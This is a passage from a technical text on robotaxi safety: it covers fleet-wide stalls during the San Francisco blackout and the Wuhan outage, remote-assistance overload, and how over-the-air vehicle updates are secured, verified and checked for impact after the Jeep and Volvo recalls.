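A stationary car is harmless in a parking bay but an obstacle on a fast road. A driver approaching at 80 km/h needs about 75 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as for the motorway warning earlier. If the van in front swerves around the stationary car at the last moment, the driver behind may have only 30 metres. A stopped car can also harm people elsewhere by blocking an ambulance, which a hazard analysis that considers only collisions will miss.

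The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition to SAE J3016, the document that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must deal with its own failures, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

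Stopping in the lane is sometimes the best choice left, because a car with failed steering or blinded sensors may do more damage by changing lanes. But losing remote advice leaves the car's sensors, steering and brakes intact, so a safety case that accepts a stop in the lane for that reason needs a much stronger argument than one that accepts it for failed steering or sensors.

Some operators can move a stranded car remotely, but only when the link is working and a staff member is free. Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 had never used it outside training.

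### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages.

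Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and sped up parking the cars or recalling them to the depot.

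Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the commission's category for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as the average was about two stops per car. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each add one to the total. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

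The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments as well. City staff identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. In three cases Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- The first crew sent to the substation fire arrived at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in.
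- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, 21 minutes after the city had first told operators to avoid the area.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 pm.

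SFMTA concedes that it cannot use its records to cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. The 5 pm surge cannot explain the obstruction at the substation, which came more than two hours earlier. Before Waymo gave its account, Smith had suggested three possible causes for the jams: a failed mobile network, cars that rejected the advice they received, or poor handling when requests exceeded what staff could answer. Waymo's account fits the third.

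Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo has increased training for hotline staff and created a system for setting priorities. Marking a region should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks where junctions are most confusing, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross safely without those checks. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, but a person had confirmed an unknown number of them.

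The blackout marker also covers only blackouts. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo withdrew the fleet before the next storms. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported a halt to rides from 23 November, ahead of the Thanksgiving holiday.

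### How a help desk fills up

An invented example shows how suddenly overload sets in. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. The average number of operators needed is

A = N × r × T

where N is the number of cars, r the number of requests per car per minute and T the minutes that each request takes. If each car asks for help once every two hours, A is 800 × 1/120 × 1, or about 7. With 20 operators on duty and requests that arrive independently, only about one request in 40,000 has to wait.

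If the traffic lights fail and each car sends a request once for every ten minutes of driving, A rises to 80. At first, 80 requests arrive every minute and the operators complete 20. About 380 cars are stopped after ten minutes and 570 after half an hour. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the number levels off at 600, three-quarters of the fleet, with 200 cars still driving. Each request then waits 29 minutes for an operator.

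The operators reach their limit when each car sends a request once every 40 minutes, three times the normal rate. The table lists single changes that would each bring the load back down to 20. A real service would need some margin beyond these figures.

| Remedy | Change needed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More operators | From 20 to 80 | Most of them have nothing to do on a normal day |
| Fewer cars | From 800 to 200 | Cars may have to cross dark junctions to leave |
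| Shorter requests | From 60 seconds to 15 | Hurried answers are more often wrong |
| Fewer requests | From one every 10 minutes to one every 40 | Cars proceed without a human check |

According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The example has 40 cars per operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 cars each. Only the ratios are comparable, because Waymo's assistants usually answer within seconds and no company would tell Markey how often its cars ask for help. Without that rate, outsiders cannot calculate how close a fleet is to saturation.

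Waymo spreads its remote assistants over four sites and reassigns work if one fails. This protects against losing a site but adds no staff when demand rises everywhere. Zoox monitors its staff's workload in real time and will bring in more people or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Withdrawing cars works best before requests start to queue, since a car waiting for an answer cannot easily return to its depot.

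### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police confirmed that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Their preliminary judgement was "system failure", with the cause still under investigation. They reported no injuries. A traffic officer said in a video published by the news outlet The Paper that at least 100 cars were affected.

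Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car had stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. About half an hour later, an automated voice gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Online videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

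Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a lost connection with the back end more than to a fault in the driving software. An unnamed industry source suggested to The Paper that a safety self-check had stopped the cars by design. Both may be right, since a lost connection could trigger such a check. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, presented this sequence as fact without citing an investigation. A wrong reply from a working server or an expired security certificate could also stop a whole fleet at once.

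On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the investigation's conclusions. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had returned to three districts by early August. A month later the company had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The city does not appear to have published its conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes address the cause.

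According to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, the authorities responded by halting new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, not only in Wuhan. The pause lasted some months. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that authorisations were in force again, and Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reported a new test licence in Shenzhen for the developer Momenta. Drafters completed a mandatory national standard in June and submitted it for approval. According to 凤凰网, it would require a car to cope on its own when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

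### Why a whole fleet can stop together

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several things analysts had counted as separate. Reliability figures for individual cars hardly reveal such failures. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 running around the clock breaks down once in 1,000 hours from a fault of its own and blocks the road for half an hour, an average of 0.5 cars are out of action at any moment. If the breakdowns are independent, a hundred cars will in practice never be out of action at once.

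If a server fault also stops every car once in five years, each car's failure rate rises from 1.00 to 1.02 per 1,000 hours. Nobody would notice that change in the statistics, but on one day the city would have 1,000 stopped cars. Evidence based on distance driven has the same weakness. FintecDaily cites Baidu's figure of more than 240 million driverless kilometres, and one evening in Wuhan barely changes any average over that distance. A safety case for a fleet therefore needs a separate claim about how many cars can stop at the same time, and for how long.

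The event that causes a failure can also disable the remedies for it. The San Francisco blackout put out traffic signals, which triggered the cars' requests for remote help. It also cut power at Waymo's own facilities, and the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because of that power loss alone. Emergency calls rose by about 40%, which made each blocked street more serious, and congestion slowed anyone who might have cleared the streets. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. They had to be freed in the right order, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

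### Evidence for a bad day, and its price

A load test could replay the requests of 20 December against the fleet size planned for next year, with real staff at real consoles. The useful results are the longest wait and what the cars do once the staff can no longer keep up. The test needs repeating as the fleet grows, because Waymo's confirmations had worked at a smaller scale. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, looking at training, daily practice and whether staff were advising rather than driving, but such an audit can't replace a load test because it doesn't show how long the queue becomes at ten times the usual demand.

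In fault injection, testers deliberately cut the link, delay its messages, or keep it open while withholding the service's response, a failure that a connection timeout misses. They should record whether the car stops and where it ends up, and include elevated roads and tunnels with no shoulder. They can do most of this testing in simulation and on closed tracks.

A drill for a region-wide outage takes away the traffic signals, the depot's power, part of the mobile network and the hotline together. SFMTA wants California to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, with tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, exercises on the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle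 an earthquake.

The fallback must also be independent of whatever has failed. A second mobile network adds little if its masts lose power in the same blackout. A pull-over manoeuvre is independent only if the car already has the map and permission it needs. Engineers can check this by running the manoeuvre with every outside connection removed.

These measures are expensive and reduce convenience somewhat. In the invented example, staffing 60 more operator seats day and night takes about 250 full-time employees, most of whom are idle until there is a power outage. Withdrawing the fleet before a storm is cheaper, but it takes away rides when people may need them most, and a false alarm takes them away for no benefit. Drills on public roads can cause the jams they are meant to prevent. Better onboard fallback reduces the need for extra staff and early withdrawals, but it has to work in the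 situations that trigger requests for remote help, which are the hardest to test.

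## Showing that the car runs the intended software

An update passes through several computers, and often several companies, between the programmer's source code and the running ECU. An error or attack at any step can change the software, so the manufacturer needs evidence from every step to show that the car runs the tested version.

Much of this evidence relies on hashes, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints of files. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

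| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A compiler turns source code into an image, the file that an ECU runs | Provenance record, image hash, matching hash from an independent rebuild |
| Signing | Authorised staff sign the image's hash | Signatures that anyone with the public key can check |
| Distribution | A server selects images for one car | Signed instructions for that car |
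| Checks in the car | ECUs compare the image with its signed description | A pass, or an error code naming the failed check |
| Installation | The ECU stores the new image and switches to it | Installation log and signed version report |
| Start-up | The ECU loads its programs one after another | Signed record of their hashes |

### From source code to a signed file

A provenance record lists the source code revision, compiler, build settings and machine used to produce a software image. Investigators can use it to trace the image back to reviewed code. However, an attacker who controls the build server can insert malicious code and still produce a normal-looking record.

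Reproducible builds expose tampering on a build server. Engineers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as embedded dates and file paths, so that the same source and tools always produce the same image, bit for bit. A second team then rebuilds the image on its own machines and compares the hashes. If somebody has tampered with one team's build server, the hashes differ. But the hashes still match if the source code is malicious or if both teams use the same compromised compiler.

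Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, does not cover compromised build systems or malware inside a trusted package. For these, it points to tools such as in-toto, which signs a record of each step in a software supply chain. With Uptane alone, a manufacturer can show that a car received the file the manufacturer signed, but not that the file matches the reviewed source code.

### Two repositories and four roles

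If cars rely on a single update server, an attacker who steals its signing key can send them any software. Uptane divides the authority between two repositories. The image repository stores software images and signed descriptions of them. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its keys offline. The director repository selects the images a particular car should install. It looks up the car's ECUs in a private database and signs instructions on demand, so its keys have to be online, where attackers can reach them more easily.

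Each repository has four roles, and each role has its own keys:

- Root distributes and revokes the public keys for all four roles.
- Targets signs the images' filenames, sizes and hashes.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current versions of the targets files.
- Timestamp signs a pointer to the latest snapshot, which tells a car whether there is anything new.

A role can require several signatures, such as two out of three, so that one stolen key is useless by itself. The manufacturer can also let the supplier of a brake controller sign that controller's images.

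In full verification, an ECU installs an image only if the descriptions from the director and image repositories match. If an attacker steals the director's keys and instructs a brake controller to install malicious code, the controller rejects the image because the image repository has no matching description. The attacker might instead choose an authentic image made for different hardware, but the signed description can include a hardware identifier, which the controller checks.

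Replaying an old version is harder to stop, because its signatures are still valid. Every signed file therefore has a version number and an expiry date, and each image should have a counter that rises with every release. An ECU rejects numbers lower than those it already holds. The expiry date protects against a freeze attack, in which somebody keeps resending the car's current instructions so that it never receives a newer fix. This protection works only if the ECU has the correct time.

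A bundle of images can be harmful even when every image in it is authentic. For example, a new camera image may send messages in a format that an old brake image can't read. The snapshot file stops an attacker from combining descriptions from different dates, and the director has to check for dependencies and conflicts between images. An attacker with the director's keys can bypass the director's check by choosing the combination of images.

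Some ECUs are too weak to run all these checks. Uptane requires full verification from the primary ECU, which downloads updates for the others, but lets secondary ECUs use partial verification. At a minimum, they check the time and the director's targets file.

After an update attempt, each ECU signs a version report that lists the name, length and hashes of its installed image, any attack it detected, and a nonce (a number used only once). The primary ECU combines the reports into a manifest and sends it to the director. The manufacturer can then compare the reported hashes with those of its approved software. This includes the software identified by each RXSWIN, a number that links approved software to a UN regulation.

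### Formal analysis of two update designs

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, searched Uptane's design for flaws with two automated tools. Tamarin, which analyses cryptographic protocols, determined for each message whether an attacker could forge it, only replay it, or do neither. Kind 2, a model checker, then searched for any sequence of events in which an attacker with those powers could violate a stated property.

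Their model had one primary ECU and two secondary ECUs with partial verification. They checked eight properties, such as never accepting an older image, against nine threat models that ranged from no attacker to a compromised supply chain. They found five known attacks and six new ones. The table gives a selection.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Control of the car's outside connection | An ECU keeps accepting outdated instructions |
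| Manifest replay | Control of the car's outside connection | The director chooses updates from outdated information |
| Mixed bundle | Access to the car's internal network as well | ECUs run incompatible versions |
| Rollback | Internal access and the director's keys | An ECU installs an older image |
| Arbitrary software | Internal access and the director's keys | An ECU accepts the attacker's code |

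The arbitrary-software attack is the most serious. Earlier work assumed that it required keys from the image repository as well as the director's keys. But a secondary ECU with partial verification never checks the image repository, so an attacker inside the car's network who has stolen the director's keys can bypass the primary ECU's checks and send the secondary ECU instructions signed with those keys. Full verification on every safety-related ECU would prevent this bypass but would require more capable hardware.

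The freeze attack needs no stolen keys. The attacker blocks messages that contain the current time and replays old instructions, which appear not to have expired. The standard didn't clearly require an ECU to stop when it received no valid time. In the manifest replay, the attacker intercepts a manifest and delivers it later, and the director accepts it as new because it hasn't received that manifest's nonce before. Uptane's maintainers confirmed the findings and addressed the manifest replays in version 2.1, but the freeze problem was still open when the paper appeared.

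When an attacker was present, the tools found no attack in 20 combinations of property and threat model. According to the paper's text, 14 of these were proved and six were unresolved because the tool ran out of time, but its results table shows 17 proved and three unresolved. The proofs cover a simplified version of the written design that leaves out delegated signing. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test.

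Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022) attacked Uptane's now-obsolete reference implementation in *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*. The implementation resisted many of their attacks, but some results suggested that it was vulnerable to eavesdropping and denial of service.

UniSUF (Unified Software Update Framework) is a rival design in which a producer creates a package for one specific vehicle, and a consumer component unpacks it and installs the software on the ECUs. In *Towards a formal verification of secure vehicle software updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) modelled UniSUF in ProVerif, another tool for analysing cryptographic protocols. They conclude that they proved that keys and software stay secret, software is authentic and unchanged, nobody can restore an old version, steps happen in the right order, and every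 update process eventually ends.

This doesn't show that UniSUF is safer than Uptane, because the two teams assumed different attackers and checked different properties. The last property only requires the process to end "regardless of success or error", so an attacker who makes every update fail does not violate it. Kim Strandberg of Volvo Cars, first author of the original UniSUF proposal, also co-wrote the verification, so an independent analysis would add confidence.

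### Installing without stranding the car

An authentic image can still disable a car if the installation goes wrong, so the car has to check preconditions before starting. Uptane's examples are that the vehicle is parked and that the ECU has a backup of its current image. A manufacturer would normally also require enough battery charge to finish and a way to prevent driving during the installation.

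The simplest update method erases the old image and writes the new one in its place. If the power fails before the new image is fully written, the ECU may no longer start. An ECU with two memory partitions can run from one while it writes the new image to the other. It checks the new image, switches partitions at the next start, and switches back if the new image fails to run. The second partition doubles the flash memory needed for the software, which Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026), in *Patchlings*, consider impractical for small ECUs.

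Uptane allows an ECU without spare storage to overwrite its current image with the new one and check it afterwards. The primary ECU will already have checked the new image, and the standard recommends keeping a backup elsewhere in the car. If the update still fails, the ECU has no working software until the backup is restored.

Many updates change several ECUs that have to work together. Suppose an update covers ten ECUs, and each installation succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. About 1% of cars then have at least one failure, or 10,000 cars in a fleet of a million. A staged release limits how many cars face the problem at once, but each affected car still needs a consistent set of software. An all-or-nothing procedure provides one:

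1. Each ECU writes its new image to the spare partition, checks it and reports that it is ready.
2. Once all are ready, a coordinating ECU stores the decision to switch in permanent memory and informs the others.
3. Each ECU restarts from the new partition and tests itself.
4. If every test succeeds, the coordinator confirms the update. Otherwise it orders all of them back to the old partition.

If the power fails during step 3, the coordinator reads the stored decision at the next start and either completes the change or reverses it. The car must not drive until the coordinator has finished. Engineers can test this by cutting the power at many moments and checking that the car always ends up with the complete old set or the complete new one.

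Allowing the car to return to its previous software conflicts with protection against old versions. The car needs the previous version when the new one fails, but an attacker may want to restore it because it contains a known vulnerability. One solution is to keep the previous version available until step 4 and only then raise the lowest release number that each ECU accepts. If one ECU raises its number earlier, it can no longer go back with the others, and the car is left with a mix of old and new versions.

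For faults that appear weeks later, the manufacturer can instead publish the old code again under a higher release number. The code then passes the rollback check, but only because authorised staff have signed it as a new release. This doesn't help if the old code has a vulnerability that attackers are already using. The manufacturer may then have to switch the function off until it has a secure, working version.

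### Patching a microcontroller while it runs

Small ECUs often have no room for a second partition, and retesting a complete image can take months. Patchlings, developed by Liu and colleagues at UC Irvine and Bosch, instead adds small patches to the existing image without a restart.

Developers build placeholders into the original software, at the start of each function and each phase of a task. When the program reaches a placeholder, it checks whether the current task has a patch for that location. A patch can run before the original code or replace the whole section, but it can't jump into the middle of it. The patch runs only in the tasks its developers selected, even if other tasks use the same function.

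A patch adds code that takes time to run, which can make a brake controller miss a deadline. Each task therefore includes a time reserve from the beginning. If the reserve is 10 microseconds, the processor waits for all 10 when there is no patch, and for 6 when a patch needs at most 4. The task takes about as long with the patch as without it, if the developers determined the worst-case times correctly.

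New patches go into unused flash memory after the existing ones, because erasing flash blocks the processor for too long. Liu and colleagues took measurements with two small operating systems on an NXP S32K148 automotive test board.

| Measurement | FreeRTOS | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in image size | 6.45% | 6.34% |
| Delay at a placeholder, no patch | 2.1 µs | 1.5 µs |
| Delay at a placeholder, with patch | 3.9 µs | up to 3.3 µs |
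| Longest block while storing a patch | 69 µs | 44 µs |
| Block while erasing flash, for comparison | 5,920 µs | 5,920 µs |

A simulated brake task never missed its 500-microsecond deadline while the board loaded a patch for an unrelated task. Erasing flash memory would have blocked the processor for almost 12 times that long. The team also fixed seven known vulnerabilities in the two operating systems. The patched code took between 3% and 288% longer to run than code with an ordinary fix. The 288% increase was for a function that takes only 1.6 microseconds, and none of the seven patches added more than 7 microseconds.

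Liu and colleagues argue that developers need to retest only the patched tasks. The timing results support this, but a patched task may pass a different value to other tasks or ECUs, and the brake experiment didn't cover that. The team tested a board, not a car, and designed the system to suit ASIL D but didn't have it certified. Patchlings can't directly withdraw a patch. Developers can replace it with an empty one, but this doesn't restore data that the patch has already changed.

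Patches also make the car's software harder to identify. If ten patches can each be present or absent, one image has 1,024 possible variants, or 11 if every car has to install them in order. Either way, the image's hash no longer identifies what the ECU runs, so the version report has to list the patches too.

### Proving what started

In secure boot, each program checks the signature of the next one before starting it. This blocks unsigned software, but it gives the back end no proof of which signed version is running. Measured boot creates a record that can serve as that proof:

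1. When the ECU receives power, a small program in unchangeable memory starts first. All later steps depend on it.
2. It calculates the hash of the next program, called the measurement, and passes it to a security chip. The chip has a register that starts at zero.
3. The chip updates the register with new = H(old || measurement), where H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end.
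4. Only then does the first program start the next one, which measures its successor in the same way.

After three programs with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register contains

H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃)

The final value depends on the order of the measurements, as a simplified example shows. Suppose H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, measurements of 12 and then 45 give 12 and then 29, while the opposite order gives 45 and then 27.

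Software can add measurements to the register but can't set its value directly. By the time a malicious program starts running, the register already includes its hash. To hide, the program would have to find another measurement that returns the register to the expected value, which is easy with the toy rule but practically impossible with a cryptographic hash.

Attestation delivers this record to the back end. The back end sends a new nonce, and the chip signs the nonce and the register value with a key that never leaves the chip. The ECU returns the signature with a list of the individual measurements. The back end checks the signature and nonce, recalculates the chain from the list, and compares each measurement with its approved hashes. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a report from before the car was compromised.

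Attestation is stronger evidence than an ordinary version report. If the ECU's own software fills in the hash in a version report, malicious software with access to the signing key can report the approved hash. Attestation covers only what the ECU loaded at start-up, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in the running program can change its behaviour without changing the register that holds the measurements. Settings, calibration data and patches appear in the record only if a program measures them.

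The same method can identify the software on a server. A security chip or the processor measures the server's software and signs the result, and the car or a separate checking service verifies it before trusting the server. Having every car check every server would be slow, so the operator can instead keep the key for signing road warnings in a store that releases it only to servers with approved measurements. A valid signature then shows that the warning came from approved software.

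This reveals some server-only changes that would otherwise leave no trace in the car. The operator has to measure rule files, maps and learned models too, because a change to any of them can alter the service's responses while the program stays the same. The operator also has to approve new measurements whenever the cloud provider updates a measured part of the platform. Live data, such as the latest road temperatures, change too often for a list of approved measurements, so they need other checks.

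### One argument for safety and security

A manufacturer still has to connect these records to its safety case. Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues propose a reusable template for this in *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*. It combines the requirements of ISO 26262 with those of SAE J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. Developers write the template before they build the product, specifying what evidence each claim needs and what counts as good enough. This makes it harder to choose criteria later to fit the results.

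Six claims support the conclusion that the vehicle is safe and secure over its lifetime:

- Its requirements are correct.
- The implementation meets them.
- The vehicle stays safe when somebody maintains it.
- It operates within its stated assumptions.
- The developers comply with the rules for configuration management.
- They comply with the rules for change management.

Over-the-air updates mainly affect the maintenance claim, which has a safety branch and a security branch. The safety concern is that no technician is present to test the car after the update. For security, Chowdhury and colleagues diagrammed how data reaches the car, listed threats such as forged identity, tampering and denial of service, and turned the countermeasures into acceptance criteria.

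A Python implementation of Uptane failed one of the template's criteria. Its primary ECU sent nonces from the secondary ECUs to the time server in unsigned requests, so an attacker could remove some of the nonces and only some ECUs would accept the new time. If the ECUs required a recent time before installing an update, only part of the car would update. Signing the request prevents this. A reviewer who looked only at how the system protects the software images could easily have missed the flaw, since the attack doesn't change them.

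The template's security branch covers only protecting the download, and its safety branch follows ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448, which was still in development at the time. The template therefore has no explicit place for evidence about hazards such as braking for a shadow.

Chowdhury and colleagues mention an infotainment update that made a heads-up display restart repeatedly, with bright purple flashes in front of the driver. Signatures, matching hashes and attestation show only that the intended software is running, so they would not have prevented this. The safety of that software depends on what the update changed and how well the manufacturer tested it.

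## Finding what an update can affect and testing it again

Two recalls in 2025 began with genuine updates that the manufacturers meant to send. One update could cut a Jeep's drive power and the other could disable a Volvo's brakes, although each manufacturer was trying to fix something else.

### A telematics patch and a camera fix

The Jeep Wrangler 4xe is a plug-in hybrid with a telematics unit, which connects it to the mobile network, and a hybrid control processor, which helps manage its drive power. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer, FCA US, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that an over-the-air update might cause "incomplete communication" between the telematics unit and the processor. The processor could then reset while the car was moving and cut the drive power without warning.

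FCA US's records of the problem begin on 10 October 2025. By 14 October NHTSA had over 200 complaints, and two days later the company declared a safety defect. The recall covers 24,238 vehicles. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

According to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, the update was meant to patch the telematics system. FCA US named the telematics software, the part that changed, as the component involved and left the cause field blank. NHTSA's reply, *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), classifies the same recall by the function that failed, under propulsion software. Engineers have to find the connection between the part an update changes and the functions it can disrupt before they release the update.

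The first remedy was a server change. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers that the company had prevented further power losses with "an update to the backend policy" while it worked on a final fix. Dealers also had to stop selling the affected cars. The notice doesn't describe the policy, but while the interim remedy lasted, these cars depended at least partly on a setting outside them to keep moving, and anyone who changed that setting needed to know this.

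Volvo's fault was more dangerous. It affected plug-in hybrids in "B" mode and electric cars in one-pedal mode, two settings that use the electric motor to slow the car. If the driver coasted downhill long enough without touching the pedals, pressing the brake pedal could produce no braking. In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), dated 12 June, Volvo traced the fault to software version 3.5.14, released on 25 April, and gave the coasting time as 100 seconds. In the amended version, which NHTSA received on 24 June, Volvo changed the time to 90 seconds and reduced the number of US cars from 14,014 to 11,469. Volvo blamed a faulty software modification and reported three accidents without injuries. Carscoops describes a dashcam video of one failure, in which an XC90 speeds up on a mountain road, hits an embankment and nearly rolls over.

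Version 3.5.14 was also the remedy for a rear-view camera that sometimes showed no picture when the driver reversed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025) covers 413,151 US cars with that problem and lists only the camera module's software as the component involved. Volvo Car USA's dealer bulletin, *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025), lists 3.5.14 as the corrective version. NHTSA later confirmed that the brake defect came from the camera remedy. The bulletin calls the software a "Total Upgrade", which suggests a package for the whole car rather than a patch for one module.

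It didn't reliably fix the camera either. Volvo began investigating further camera complaints in July 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026), Volvo replaced the camera recall with a new one for the same number of cars. Cars it had already repaired need the new remedy too.

Volvo received the first report of brake trouble on 13 May and took until 11 June to reproduce it. This was difficult partly because a car at 50 km/h coasts 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, so a tester needs a long hill and has to keep both feet off the pedals. An ordinary brake test on a flat track lasts a few seconds and never reaches the faulty state. According to Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025), version 3.6.4 corrects the fault and most owners could receive it over the air. About 1,000 cars still lacked it in mid-July. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) shows that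 the number had fallen to 82 by 30 April 2026.

### From a changed file to a list of tests

Impact analysis is the work of finding which functions, requirements, tests and safety claims a change may affect. Engineers keep a map of the car in which each program, message, requirement and test has links to the items that depend on it. They then take four steps:

1. List everything that differs between the old and new releases, including settings and server rules.
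2. Follow the links from each changed item, then the links from the items found, until nothing new appears.
3. Mark every safety goal reached. A safety goal is the top-level requirement that deals with a hazard, such as "the car does not lose drive power without warning".
4. Decide for each marked goal what to repeat: the hazard rating, the fault analysis, certain tests, or nothing, with a written reason.

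The first step is easy to automate, because any file with a new hash belongs on the list. In Volvo's case, comparing hashes would have shown immediately that a release meant for the camera also changed the brake module. If Volvo did this analysis, it must have missed the fault at a later step, perhaps when choosing tests.

The second step is harder because items can depend on each other in several ways. The table applies this step to the Jeep. FCA US has confirmed only the data link, so the other examples are assumptions about how such a car might work.

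| Link | What the engineer asks | Jeep example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which ECUs read this unit's messages? | The hybrid controller communicates with the telematics unit |
| Timing | Which ECUs wait for them, and for how long? | The controller waits for the rest of an incomplete message |
| Shared resource | Which ECUs use the same network, memory or power supply? | Extra telematics traffic delays messages from other ECUs |
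| Requirement | Which requirements assume that this unit behaves in a certain way? | "Maintain drive power" assumes that messages arrive complete |

These links lead from the telematics software to an incomplete message, then to a controller reset and a loss of drive power. The engineers would then connect a real hybrid controller to the new telematics software and cut messages short at different points while the simulated car is moving. Testing the telematics unit alone isn't enough, because it may still meet its own specification.

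If the map shows the telematics unit connected only to the mobile network and the owner's phone app, the search will stop there and miss the hazard. Even if the map includes the data link to the hybrid controller, an engineer may reason that the controller can drive the car without telematics data and look no further. A diagram of normal data flows doesn't show that an incomplete message makes the controller reset. Engineers can look for such effects by using the guide words from the depot analysis to ask what happens if each message is lost, excessive, too short or intermittent.

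ISO 26262 also requires "freedom from interference", which means a fault in one part must not cause a safety-related failure in another. If engineers show that the hybrid controller keeps running whatever the telematics unit sends it, they can remove that path from the map. They can record this guarantee in a contract between the two components. The guarantee holds for many telematics updates, until somebody changes the controller.

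Adding every conceivable link would make the analysis useless. Suppose each ECU links to three others, and no two links lead to the same ECU. A single change then reaches 3 ECUs within one step, 12 within two, 39 within three and 120 within four, which is more than many cars contain. The engineers would have to retest everything, so they need reasons for leaving links out as well as for putting them in.

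Kokaly (2017) cites an earlier study in which engineers had more trouble working out how a change affects requirements, specifications and test cases than how it affects source code. They also complained of information overload, and three of the most senior found it hard even to understand their own systems.

### Building the map during development

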